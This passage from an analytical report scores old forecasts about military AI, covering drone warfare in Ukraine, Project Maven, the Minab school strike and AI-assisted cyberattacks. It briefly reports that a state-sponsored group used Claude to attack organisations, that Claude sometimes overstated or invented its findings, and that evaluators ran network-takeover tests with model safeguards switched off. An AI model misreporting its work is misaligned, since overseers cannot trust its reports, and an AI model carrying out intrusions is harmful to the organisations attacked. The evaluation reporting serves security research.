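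Ukraine has an interest in this conclusion, but readable software is much stronger evidence than the UN panel had in Libya, because investigators can see what the program was searching for. If the investigators are right, the attack also broke with earlier practice. The ICRC observed in 2021 that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, in restricted areas without civilians and under close human supervision.

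The signatories' forecast is right even if the investigators are wrong, because it was only about what would be feasible. In September, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) described a test in which a Swedish drone selected and bombed its own target inside an area that a person had drawn on a map. The test came eleven years after the letter, well short of "decades".

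### An arms race

The letter's arms-race claim was a conditional warning, and the condition was met within two years. The Belfer Center describes AI as far from a strategic military priority before 2017. In April of that year the Pentagon set up Project Maven to bring machine learning into its work, and China's 2017 plan and Putin's remark followed within months. China's military also invested heavily in robots and swarms, although in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) found it difficult to judge from outside how sophisticated the results were.

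It is less clear whether a global arms race followed. If the term means that rivals build weapons in answer to each other's weapons, Russia and Ukraine are certainly in one. The jamming of drones led to fibre-optic cables and guidance software, and the software led to a search for defences against it. The Ukrainian article *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("It is no longer possible to stop the development"; LB.ua, 2026) discusses whether dummy targets can fool the drones. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) points out that the government reported more than 4,000 hits that year, but the General Staff's separate tally, which goes back to 2022, was only 3,213. The numbers are unreliable, but both armies clearly have thousands of these machines.

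Outside Ukraine the race is slower. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years to counter the size of China's forces. Several European countries are testing drones like the Swedish one. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting altogether.

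The signatories expected a major power to start the race and everyone else to join. The US, Chinese and Russian programmes came first, but the war in Ukraine accelerated development far more than any of them. Ukraine, which was not considered a major power in AI weapons in 2015, has set much of the pace. Most of the weapons involved also do not meet the letter's definition of autonomous weapons. The forecast was therefore partly right, though one outcome cannot show whether the race was "virtually inevitable".

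### Cheap and mass-produced

Between January and late April 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry spent more than 14 billion hryvnia (about $330 million) on 181,000 drones, ground robots and jammers, according to Military Times (2026). The average price was about $1,800, roughly that of a good rifle, though the smallest drones cost a few hundred dollars and a ground robot costs many times more.

The signatories expected the weapons to be cheap because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no scarce raw materials. A country can buy drone parts far more easily than enriched uranium, but the motors in small drones contain rare-earth magnets, which come mostly from China, and Beijing restricted exports of several rare earths in 2025. A country that builds drones may still depend on one supplier.

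Ground robots show how fast production can grow. Ukraine's state-backed technology programme included no companies making them in 2022 and about 300 by early 2026. The ministry planned to contract for 25,000 robots in the first half of 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, and President Volodymyr Zelensky set a target of at least 50,000 for the year, according to Kyiv Post.

The number of missions grew just as quickly. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026), a newsletter, reports 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January, 11,028 in April and 25,143 in August. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the army recorded 31,398 in October. The number therefore doubled about every four and a half months. Units earn points for each successful mission they log and can spend the points on equipment, so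 they have a reason to log every trip.

These robots are weak evidence that autonomous weapons have spread, since people operate them remotely and the vast majority of their missions are supply runs. They are good evidence, though, for the forecast's industrial claim that AI-related weapons would be cheap and quick to mass-produce.

The other half of the forecast, that all significant military powers would produce autonomous weapons, has not come true yet. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of drones a year, but in late 2025 the US Army was buying about 50,000 a year. Weapons that choose their own targets are rare everywhere. The forecast is partly right because its predictions of low prices and large numbers came true for remotely piloted drones, which the letter excluded.

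### Armed groups, assassins and warlords

A 2016 commentary summarised by CNAS (2016) warned that a debate limited to the weapons of rich democracies could miss important trends. Armed groups have since used ordinary drones in attacks. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and Hamas used similar drones against Israeli watchtowers on 7 October 2023. In both cases a person flew the drone and chose the target.

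No well-documented attack by a terrorist group has involved a weapon that picked its own target. The nearest case is Libya, where the government's side consisted largely of militias. But Turkey, a NATO member, supplied those drones, so they did not come through a black market.

The obstacles for armed groups are getting smaller. Breaking Defense reported that Ukraine built its guidance software by retraining AI models that anyone can download, and the processor in the Russian drone was an ordinary commercial product. Both make the forecast more plausible than it was in 2015, but the signatories gave no date, so it is too early to judge.

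The same verdict applies to ethnic killing. In the worst such campaign of recent years, a paramilitary force in Darfur, in western Sudan, killed large numbers of Masalit and other non-Arab people from 2023. The force had drones, but men with guns did most of the killing. Warlords with plenty of armed followers may see little need for a machine that selects victims by ethnicity, although a government short of willing soldiers might see a need for one.

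### The Harvard study's robot scenarios

Two years after the letter, Allen and Chan described five ways robots might transform military power. These were scenarios without probabilities, so the table treats each as an undated forecast.

| Scenario | Record to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons make up the bulk of forces | Drones do most of the damage in Ukraine, but people pilot most of them | Not yet due |
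| Swarms make major platforms, such as tanks and ships, obsolete | Drones restrict where these can go, but armies still want them | Not yet due |
| Robotic assassination becomes common | A few cases, with people in control | Not yet due |
| Weak actors gain long-range strike | Yemen's Houthis hit Tel Aviv in 2024 | Right |
| Military power no longer depends on population size | Ukraine replaces some soldiers with robots but still needs many | Partly right |

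The claim about long-range strike has held up best. In July 2024 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, flew a drone about 2,000 kilometres to Tel Aviv, where it killed a man. Ukraine, which had almost no long-range missiles at the start of the war, regularly uses drones to hit oil refineries deep inside Russia. Before these drones, only states with expensive missiles or air forces could strike from so far away. The drones have little autonomy, since most of them fly to a destination that a planner has chosen. The Houthis had Iranian help, so not every weak group could do the same.

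Large vehicles have become less useful but not obsolete. Farrell describes a "kill zone" near the front where drones have effectively barred trucks and armoured vehicles from supply runs, troop rotations and the evacuation of casualties. But Mukhina (2026), in *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*, reports that Ukraine has only about a fifth of the armoured vehicles it needs for medical evacuation. The company in the article has an interest in selling these vehicles, but armies do not report shortages of equipment they consider obsolete. The threat to vehicles in Ukraine comes mainly from large numbers of drones that people fly one at a time, not from swarms.

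Assassins have used robots, but rarely. In November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh near Tehran. According to press reports, the operator was in another country and software corrected for the delay in the connection. In the scenario, such killings would also be hard to trace, but Iran blamed Israel almost at once, because few others had both the motive and the means.

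The population scenario is the most interesting one for Ukraine, which has roughly a quarter as many people as Russia. Military Times reports that in summer 2025 a unit of the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade took a fortified Russian position in the Kharkiv region using only aerial drones and ground robots. The Russian soldiers signaled their surrender with a cardboard sign, and drones led them into captivity. Zelensky called it the first capture of an enemy position by unmanned systems alone.

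It has been hard to repeat. In autumn 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed robots, without soldiers, to attack Russian lines, and Russian drones defeated them, according to Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026). In September Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, still aimed to take a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). He presumably meant something harder than persuading tired soldiers to surrender.

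Robots have therefore let Ukraine's smaller army hold a long front with fewer people, but Ukraine still conscripts soldiers and has too few. It also relies on foreign money, so its strength now depends more on industry and allies and only somewhat less on population. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he thinks wars will, for political reasons, end only when people suffer and die. If he is right, machines may never fight wars for us, because a country that loses only robots will keep fighting and its enemy will look for people to attack.

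### Would a ban have worked?

Within days of the letter's release, the technology journalist Evan Ackerman objected in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, that no treaty could stop people from building such weapons because the barriers were too low. His claim remains untested because no binding treaty exists, although 130 countries now support one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

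Parts of the objection look stronger than they did in 2015. Hundreds of small Ukrainian firms have entered the business within four years, and an inspector would have trouble telling a permitted weapon from a forbidden one. As Kallenborn said of the Turkish drone, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." The only difference may be a software setting. The bans that the signatories cited as precedents, on chemical and biological weapons and on blinding lasers, cover things that inspectors can at least find and identify.

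In Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu argued that weapons treaties work only when states share a political interest in them and the weapon's drawbacks outweigh its military benefit. Bondar's hit rates suggest that this benefit has become large, at least for software that completes an attack, and Russia and Ukraine would be very unlikely to give that up now. But in 2015 no army was using such drones in battle, so governments would have given up much less by accepting a ban. The signatories may have been right that 2015 was the time to act, even if Ackerman was right that some would have obtained the weapons despite a treaty. The claim that a ban would have failed cannot be scored, because none was in force.

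### Could autonomy spare civilians?

The other common objection was that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, had described this argument in a 2013 report. Its supporters expected robots to make some errors, but wanted to compare them with the people who would otherwise make the decisions, whose conduct, Heyns noted, "is not always a very high standard". If robots did better, armies might have a duty to use them. Nasu made a similar comparison in 2021, asking why a selective drone should be less humane than long-range artillery, which hits everyone in an area.

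The war in Ukraine has confirmed the low opinion of how people behave in war. A UN commission concluded in 2025 that Russian drone pilots had deliberately hunted civilians in and around the city of Kherson. The pilots had live video and full control of their drones, so human control did not protect those civilians. But autonomous drones would have been no safer for them, because the same commanders would have chosen the targets.

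Better hit rates don't settle the matter either. They measure how often a drone reaches the target somebody gave it, and a weapon can do that very well without being able to tell a soldier from a farmer with a rifle, or a fighting soldier from a wounded one. Nasu raised both examples as unsolved problems and proposed keeping such weapons out of places where civilians might be. If the investigators are right, the use of the drone in Zaporizhzhia broke that limit. Nobody has published a comparison of civilian deaths per attack with and without a person choosing the target, so this claim cannot be scored.

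## The Pentagon's Third Offset and its dependence on AI companies

The Third Offset was the Pentagon's plan to use AI to regain its military edge over China and Russia. While American forces were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, the two countries had acquired long-range missiles and air defences that would make it much harder for the United States to fight a war in Asia or Europe. Autonomous weapons were one of the plan's five parts. Its main advocate was Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence from mid-2014 to mid-2017.

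### Two earlier offsets and a third

An offset uses better technology to make up for an enemy's greater numbers. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to deter the larger Soviet-led armies from attacking Western Europe. After the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity in the 1970s, the Pentagon developed stealth aircraft and guided weapons that rarely missed. Work cited both cases as precedents, but they are weaker evidence than he implied. Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021), in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND study for the Pentagon's historians, point out that the Soviet bloc never invaded, so nobody knows whether either offset would have worked in a war.

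By 2015 China and Russia could fire guided weapons about as far as the United States could. Robert O. Work wanted to add AI to the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. He expected this to bring a "step function increase in effectiveness", meaning a sudden jump (Eliason, 2017, *An Interview with Robert O. Work*). He had listed the five parts of the plan in a November 2015 talk, transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*.

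| Part | What Work had in mind | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning machines | Software that responds to cyberattacks, jamming and fast missiles without waiting for people | Little public evidence |
| Human-machine collaboration | Software that helps people make better decisions faster | Wide use, above all in Project Maven |
| Assisted human operations | Wearable electronics and combat apps for soldiers | The Army ordered augmented-reality goggles from Microsoft in 2021, and the start-up Anduril took over the delayed programme in 2025 |
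| Human-machine combat teaming | Crewed and uncrewed vehicles that fight together | The Air Force began flying prototype drone wingmen in 2025 |
| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that share one learning network | Still rare |

Work's favourite evidence for human-machine collaboration was a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing, so the example no longer supports his argument.

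He also set a target for ten years later, saying "if the first person through a breach isn't a fricking robot, shame on us". The Pentagon missed it, as American units did not routinely send robots in first by November 2025, although a Ukrainian brigade had captured a fortified position that summer using only drones and ground robots.

### The Defense Science Board's forecasts

Work's best-known claim, that AI had reached an "inflection point", came from the Defense Science Board, a committee of scientists, executives and retired officers that advises the Pentagon. While the board was finishing a study of autonomy, Work reported that every member of the study agreed that "we can't prove it, but we believe we are at an inflection point". The published *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) instead described a "tipping point" in the value of autonomy, and still called it difficult to quantify.

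The claim was right. People could have said the same of any technology that was improving in 2015, but the board also named a cause, global commercial demand, which did drive the progress that followed.

The board's more specific forecasts are in a table that sorts abilities into those already available, likely in the near term, or possible in the long term. The long-term list includes general-purpose reasoning, understanding a scene, transferring skills from one task to another and understanding intent. Today's AI models can do much of this. The near-term list includes dexterity, decision logic that people can inspect, and proof that a group of machines will behave as intended, all of which are still hard. It also includes natural language processing, a forecast that has held up well. The members gave no dates, so only the order can be checked, and much of it was wrong. They made the same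 mistake as the AI researchers surveyed in 2016, who expected reasoning too late and manual skill too early.

In one forecast that did have a date, the board thought that cars able to drive themselves in limited circumstances, such as on a freeway in good weather, might be on the road in large numbers by 2017. By the end of that year Tesla had sold well over 100,000 cars that could steer and brake on a freeway, but their drivers had to keep watching the road. Whether these cars "drive themselves" depends on the definition, so the forecast cannot be scored.

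Most of the study consists of 26 recommendations, which this report does not score. They include an annual competition for drone swarms, a minefield of armed underwater drones, and a system to identify what causes social movements around the world. The last recommendation was about preparing the master plan for an air campaign, which took 40 to 50 people about 12 hours for a large operation. The board wanted the Air Force to spend $25 million a year on cutting that time to one hour in stages, because a clever enemy could switch plans faster than the Americans could adapt.

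The members worried a great deal about trust and wanted people to be able to tell whether a machine was working reliably and within the limits of its competence. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* noted when the study came out that the members had not examined in depth how such systems might fail catastrophically.

### Project Maven

Work put the plan into practice in a memo of 26 April 2017, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. He wrote that the Pentagon had to adopt machine learning faster "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Maven's first task was much narrower. Drones were recording more video of Islamic State territory than analysts could watch, so Maven's staff would train software to find objects in the footage.

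The team began with six people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They had people label objects in drone footage, used the labelled examples to train image-recognition software, and added the software to existing military systems in 90-day steps. A 2017 Department of Defense news story said that the software would look for 38 classes of object and that the team wanted it in a war zone by the end of the year. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that the software reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017.

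Maven later grew from a tool for searching video into a system for managing attacks. The software company Palantir built a single display that combines data from drones, satellites, radar and text reports, and officers use it to choose and track targets. The Pentagon credits Maven with supporting air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

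Work and the board correctly forecast that AI would become a normal part of American military operations. Work also promised that it would improve decisions, but the evidence that it has is poor. Shabibi describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven's software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander ordered an attack on it, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim.

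Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. But the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017 and attacked much more often, so this does not show that Maven caused the increase. The number of those strikes that used Maven is still classified.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. President Trump at first blamed Iran. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its own inquiry.

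AI's part in the strike is disputed. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Bloomberg's sources, who were officials involved in the Pentagon's review, also blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline overstates their account, since they listed AI as only one of several causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, though he did not claim to know this from the inquiry.

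These accounts are compatible. Maven may have passed on an outdated record as its designers intended, and an officer may have approved the target because the list was long and there was little time to check it. In that case a human would have made the decision, but we could infer little from that about how carefully anyone had checked the target. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the strike is the kind of failure the board's members worried about when they wrote about trust, because people relied on a machine without knowing when its information was out of date.

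Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Using AI this way is a sensible response to outdated images, since software can easily flag a target whose latest picture is years old, but it may not help if the main problem was too few people checking.

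### Was a human always in the loop?

Allen and Chan wrote in the Harvard study that US policy required a human to always be "in the loop", which usually means that a person must approve each attack. Neither the Pentagon's 2012 policy, Directive 3000.09, nor its 2023 revision contains such a rule. Both require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

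A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then finds its own target. The directive therefore permits autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before they enter service. Some weapons are exempt from this review, such as those that defend a ship or base against a sudden attack while an operator supervises.

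The Harvard study was therefore wrong about existing policy. This was not a failed forecast, but it could lead readers to think that the United States had ruled out a kind of weapon that it had only made harder to develop. Work knew the question was open, and in January 2017 he told Eliason that how to keep humans in the decision to use lethal force was "a debate we have to have".

Even a strict rule would probably not have prevented the Minab strike. The directive covers weapons, and Maven is software that helps people choose targets. A Tomahawk usually flies to a location that people have selected, so if Petraeus is right, a human was in the loop. A Ukrainian drone developer said the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*).

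### Google, Palantir and Anthropic

The earlier offsets had relied on technology that the government largely paid for. But at a conference in spring 2016, Work said that private companies were developing most of the technology for AI and autonomy, so every rival would be able to get it, according to *Pentagon Wants Artificial Intelligence to Defeat Enemy Networks* (2016).

Allen and Chan agreed that private firms would lead in AI, and they expected strained relations between those firms and the government. They contrasted private AI budgets with the roughly $1.1 billion that the US government spent on unclassified AI research in 2015. Alphabet alone spent about $12 billion that year on all its research and development. They were right that private firms would lead, and the gap has grown since, with private investment in American AI now in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

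The Pentagon already had a difficult relationship with Silicon Valley in 2015. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, technology companies fought the government over privacy and encryption. Work told the Reagan forum that the Third Offset would fail if the Pentagon could not use the industry's talent. He also blamed government rules. Industry experts had run the planning boards for the previous offset in 1973, but by 2015 getting such a board approved would have taken 19 months, and its meetings would have had to be open to the public. The Pentagon opened an office in Silicon Valley to find useful products and explain military problems to companies. Work's warning gets no score because its condition was not met, as the department did find ways to work with the industry.

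The strain that Allen and Chan expected became public within a year. Google was Maven's first major technology partner. In spring 2018, about 4,000 of its employees signed a letter demanding that the company leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Palantir replaced Google on the project.

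The companies later returned to military work. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. That July, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Gentile and colleagues, who finished their research in 2020, had judged the Third Offset a success in bringing the Pentagon and Silicon Valley closer together. That judgment was generous so soon after Google's exit, but it looks more accurate now.

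In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic because the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Since Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, "any lawful use" could include them. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. The article *Project Maven* lists the company as a contractor that "withdrew in 2026" but omits the government's part in the break.

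The war on Iran began the next day, and Maven was reportedly still running Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab. Later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, during a wider government push for access to models before release, according to an October article in the legal publication Lawfare.

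Allen and Chan's forecast of strained relations was right. In 2018 Google's employees pushed it out of military work, and in 2026 the government cut off Anthropic, which was willing to continue on its own terms. The Pentagon now depends heavily on AI companies as a group but less on any one of them. Palantir took over when Google left, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

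### Wide use and lasting advantage

The Third Offset was meant to give the United States an advantage over China and Russia, and heavy use of AI does not show that it has done so. Work told the Reagan forum that he did not expect "an enduring 40-year advantage". In October 2016 he said that "we may only have an advantage of five years" because technology spreads so quickly (USNI News, 2016). He compared this with rifles and railways in the nineteenth century, which many armies adopted soon after the first army did.

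Work repeatedly said that the United States faced "fast followers", and he was right. The best Chinese AI models are some months behind the American ones, and in Ukraine a new drone technique may stay useful for only weeks. Work thought a fast leader could still stay ahead of them. This may be true of AI models, but it has not been tested in a war between great powers.

The war on Iran is a poor test of the Third Offset. Iran was not one of the two rivals the plan was meant to deter, and Israeli attacks in 2024 and 2025 had already badly damaged Iran's air defences. The figure of 1,000 targets shows how fast the Americans attacked, but not how much the attacks achieved or whether slower planning would have done as well.

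*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, published in 2018 soon after Work left office, described two ways AI might spread. If armies can easily adapt commercial AI, it will spread fast and early adopters will gain little. If military AI is harder to build than people expect, China and the United States could gain more from moving first. Drones in Ukraine fit the first case because their guidance software came from freely available models. Maven may be closer to the second, because its developers had years of classified video and combat use to learn from. A rival could license or copy a good image-recognition model much more easily than it could get that video and combat experience.

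Gentile and colleagues thought in 2020 that it was too early to say whether the Third Offset had offset Chinese and Russian strength. It is still impossible to say, so the claim that AI would restore the American edge cannot be judged right or wrong. The plan was meant to deter China and Russia, and neither has fought the United States since 2014, but that might have been true without the plan. Governments also keep secret much of what an outsider would need to compare their forces.

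Work also made a rarely quoted forecast that an authoritarian rival would have to copy the American way of fighting, and that this would change its armed forces and eventually its society, making war with the United States less likely. China's military has invested heavily in AI without any visible loosening of the Communist Party's control. Work gave no date, so the forecast could still prove right.

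## Cyberattack and forgery: the Harvard study's scenarios

Robert Work wanted software to respond to cyberattacks because he expected them to come too fast for people to handle. In the Harvard study, Allen and Chan expected attacks to become cheaper too. Getting into a well-defended network and staying there unnoticed took skilled people months, so only some governments and a few gangs could do it. They expected AI to largely automate such operations and make them easy to buy on the black market. Copying the software would cost almost nothing, and anyone with enough money could use it without understanding it.

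When skilled labour is the limit, an attacker can hit only as many targets a year as its trained teams can handle, and training more teams takes years. If the limit is money instead, the number of attacks depends on the budget and the price of each attempt, and the attacker can double that number in a day.

Machines were far from this in 2017. In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which seven computer systems found and repaired software flaws without human help. The winner, Mayhem, then competed against teams of people and came last.

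### What an attempt costs

The best evidence on price comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks and has AI models try to take them over. The hardest network, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It follows many standard security practices and, unlike earlier networks, has no deliberately planted weak point. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. The medians in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

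| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer model's median run cost less than three hours' pay for an American information security analyst, who earns about $60 an hour. At the median cost, $10,000 would buy about 60 attempts. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may not always succeed, because a model with a 78 percent success rate would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty.

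Models quickly completed the older tests too. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete a simpler 32-step network attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 and completed an attack on a simulated industrial site in 3 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete 80 percent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate three months earlier was eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

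Real networks are harder to attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders, and that it was smaller than most company networks. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Irregular, an outside tester, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, but none in the top category, "elite".

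The price is also for a version that criminals can't simply order. AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse or limit such work. OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to security users it has approved, so an attacker needs access as well as money to use the strongest models this way.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Criminals and spies have used weaker models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but Claude sometimes overstated or invented its findings, so people had to check them.

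A free tool then made such attacks available to many more people. Artex is open-source software that uses AI agents to test an organisation's defences. Attackers were abusing it within weeks of its release in July 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The hosting site removed it in October. A count of Artex control pages visible on the internet between June and late November came to 8,427, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal. Some of these pages belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

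On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The agency blamed free attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This resembles the black market that Allen and Chan described. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting governments, police and critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. The US cyber agency had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools (Skinner 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

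Neither warning gives the number of attacks, and the FBI named no victims. The evidence for a rise is also recent. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, at the start of November, British officials were predicting a rise but had not yet seen exploitation increase in step with the number of known flaws.

People also still choose the targets and supervise the tools. The forecast that money would replace skilled labour as the limit on attacks is therefore partly right. An unskilled attacker can now buy a great deal of skilled work, but it is effective mostly against organisations with neglected defences. The NCSC said the attackers used no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

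### More known flaws, and more in use

AI has had a larger measurable effect on the discovery of software flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by 13 November, while the tracking website CVE.ICU counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to AI. Attackers have used about 1.4 percent of the flaws, roughly the same share as before.

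Because the total has doubled, a steady share of 1.4 percent means twice as many flaws, about 670 for 2025 and 1,363 so far in 2026. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google's analysts also found that exploitation had grown by almost 100 percent. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports a lower figure from Cisco's security researchers. They found that published flaws rose 105 percent, while the number that the US government added to its list of flaws attackers are known to have used rose 37 percent. That list lags behind events because officials add a flaw only once they have evidence of an attack. All three figures are counts of flaws, and they don't measure the number of attacks because an attacker can use one flaw against thousands of organisations.

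Defenders also have less time. The median gap between a flaw's publication and its first known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

### Attack or defence

Allen and Chan did not predict whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, and their caution still looks right.

David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks attackers have the advantage for now because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. One likely reason is that defenders' mistakes do more harm. An error by an attacker's software wastes a few dollars, but a hospital's software that wrongly disconnects a ward causes the kind of disruption an attacker wants. Finding a flaw also doesn't help until someone repairs it. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used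 program for transferring data, received so many reports that since October they have handled minor flaws in public, where more people can help.

The longer term looks better for defenders. Cisco's researchers say AI has found more flaws of known types but no new type, and that it is working through a limited stock of old code. They compare this with a type of flaw that researchers identified in 2000. Discoveries of that type peaked in 2005 and then declined. Companies can also use AI to check new programs before release. Attackers had used one of the 1,415 flaws that Microsoft announced in October. The attack tools are also easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that later tools may not be.

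### The other cyber scenarios

| Scenario in the Harvard study | Record to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapons often used to kill | Deaths are very rare and usually unintended | Not yet due |
| Defenders must hand decisions to machines | Officials advise it for some decisions | Partly right |
| Interacting systems fail suddenly | Ordinary automation has done this, but no such attack is known | Not yet due |
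| Enemies poison training data | Works in experiments, with no known military case | Not yet due |
| Stolen AI tools reach the wrong hands | They did, mostly without theft | Partly right |

Allen and Chan expected killing by cyberattack to become more common as more machines went online. The clearest recent case followed a criminal attack in June 2024 on a company that analyses blood for London hospitals. A hospital trust later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. The NCSC does not expect AI to change what attackers want, which is mostly money and secrets. However, its *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

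Defenders have begun to leave some decisions to software. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI now advises organisations to let software contain an AI attack automatically but to keep human approval for payments. This division makes sense because an organisation can reconnect a computer that software cut off by mistake but may never recover a payment.

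The scenario of sudden failure resembles the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down and back up within minutes. The scenario's closest counterpart in computing so far came in October 2025, when two automated parts of Amazon's cloud service interfered with each other and took thousands of websites offline, though this involved neither AI nor an attack.

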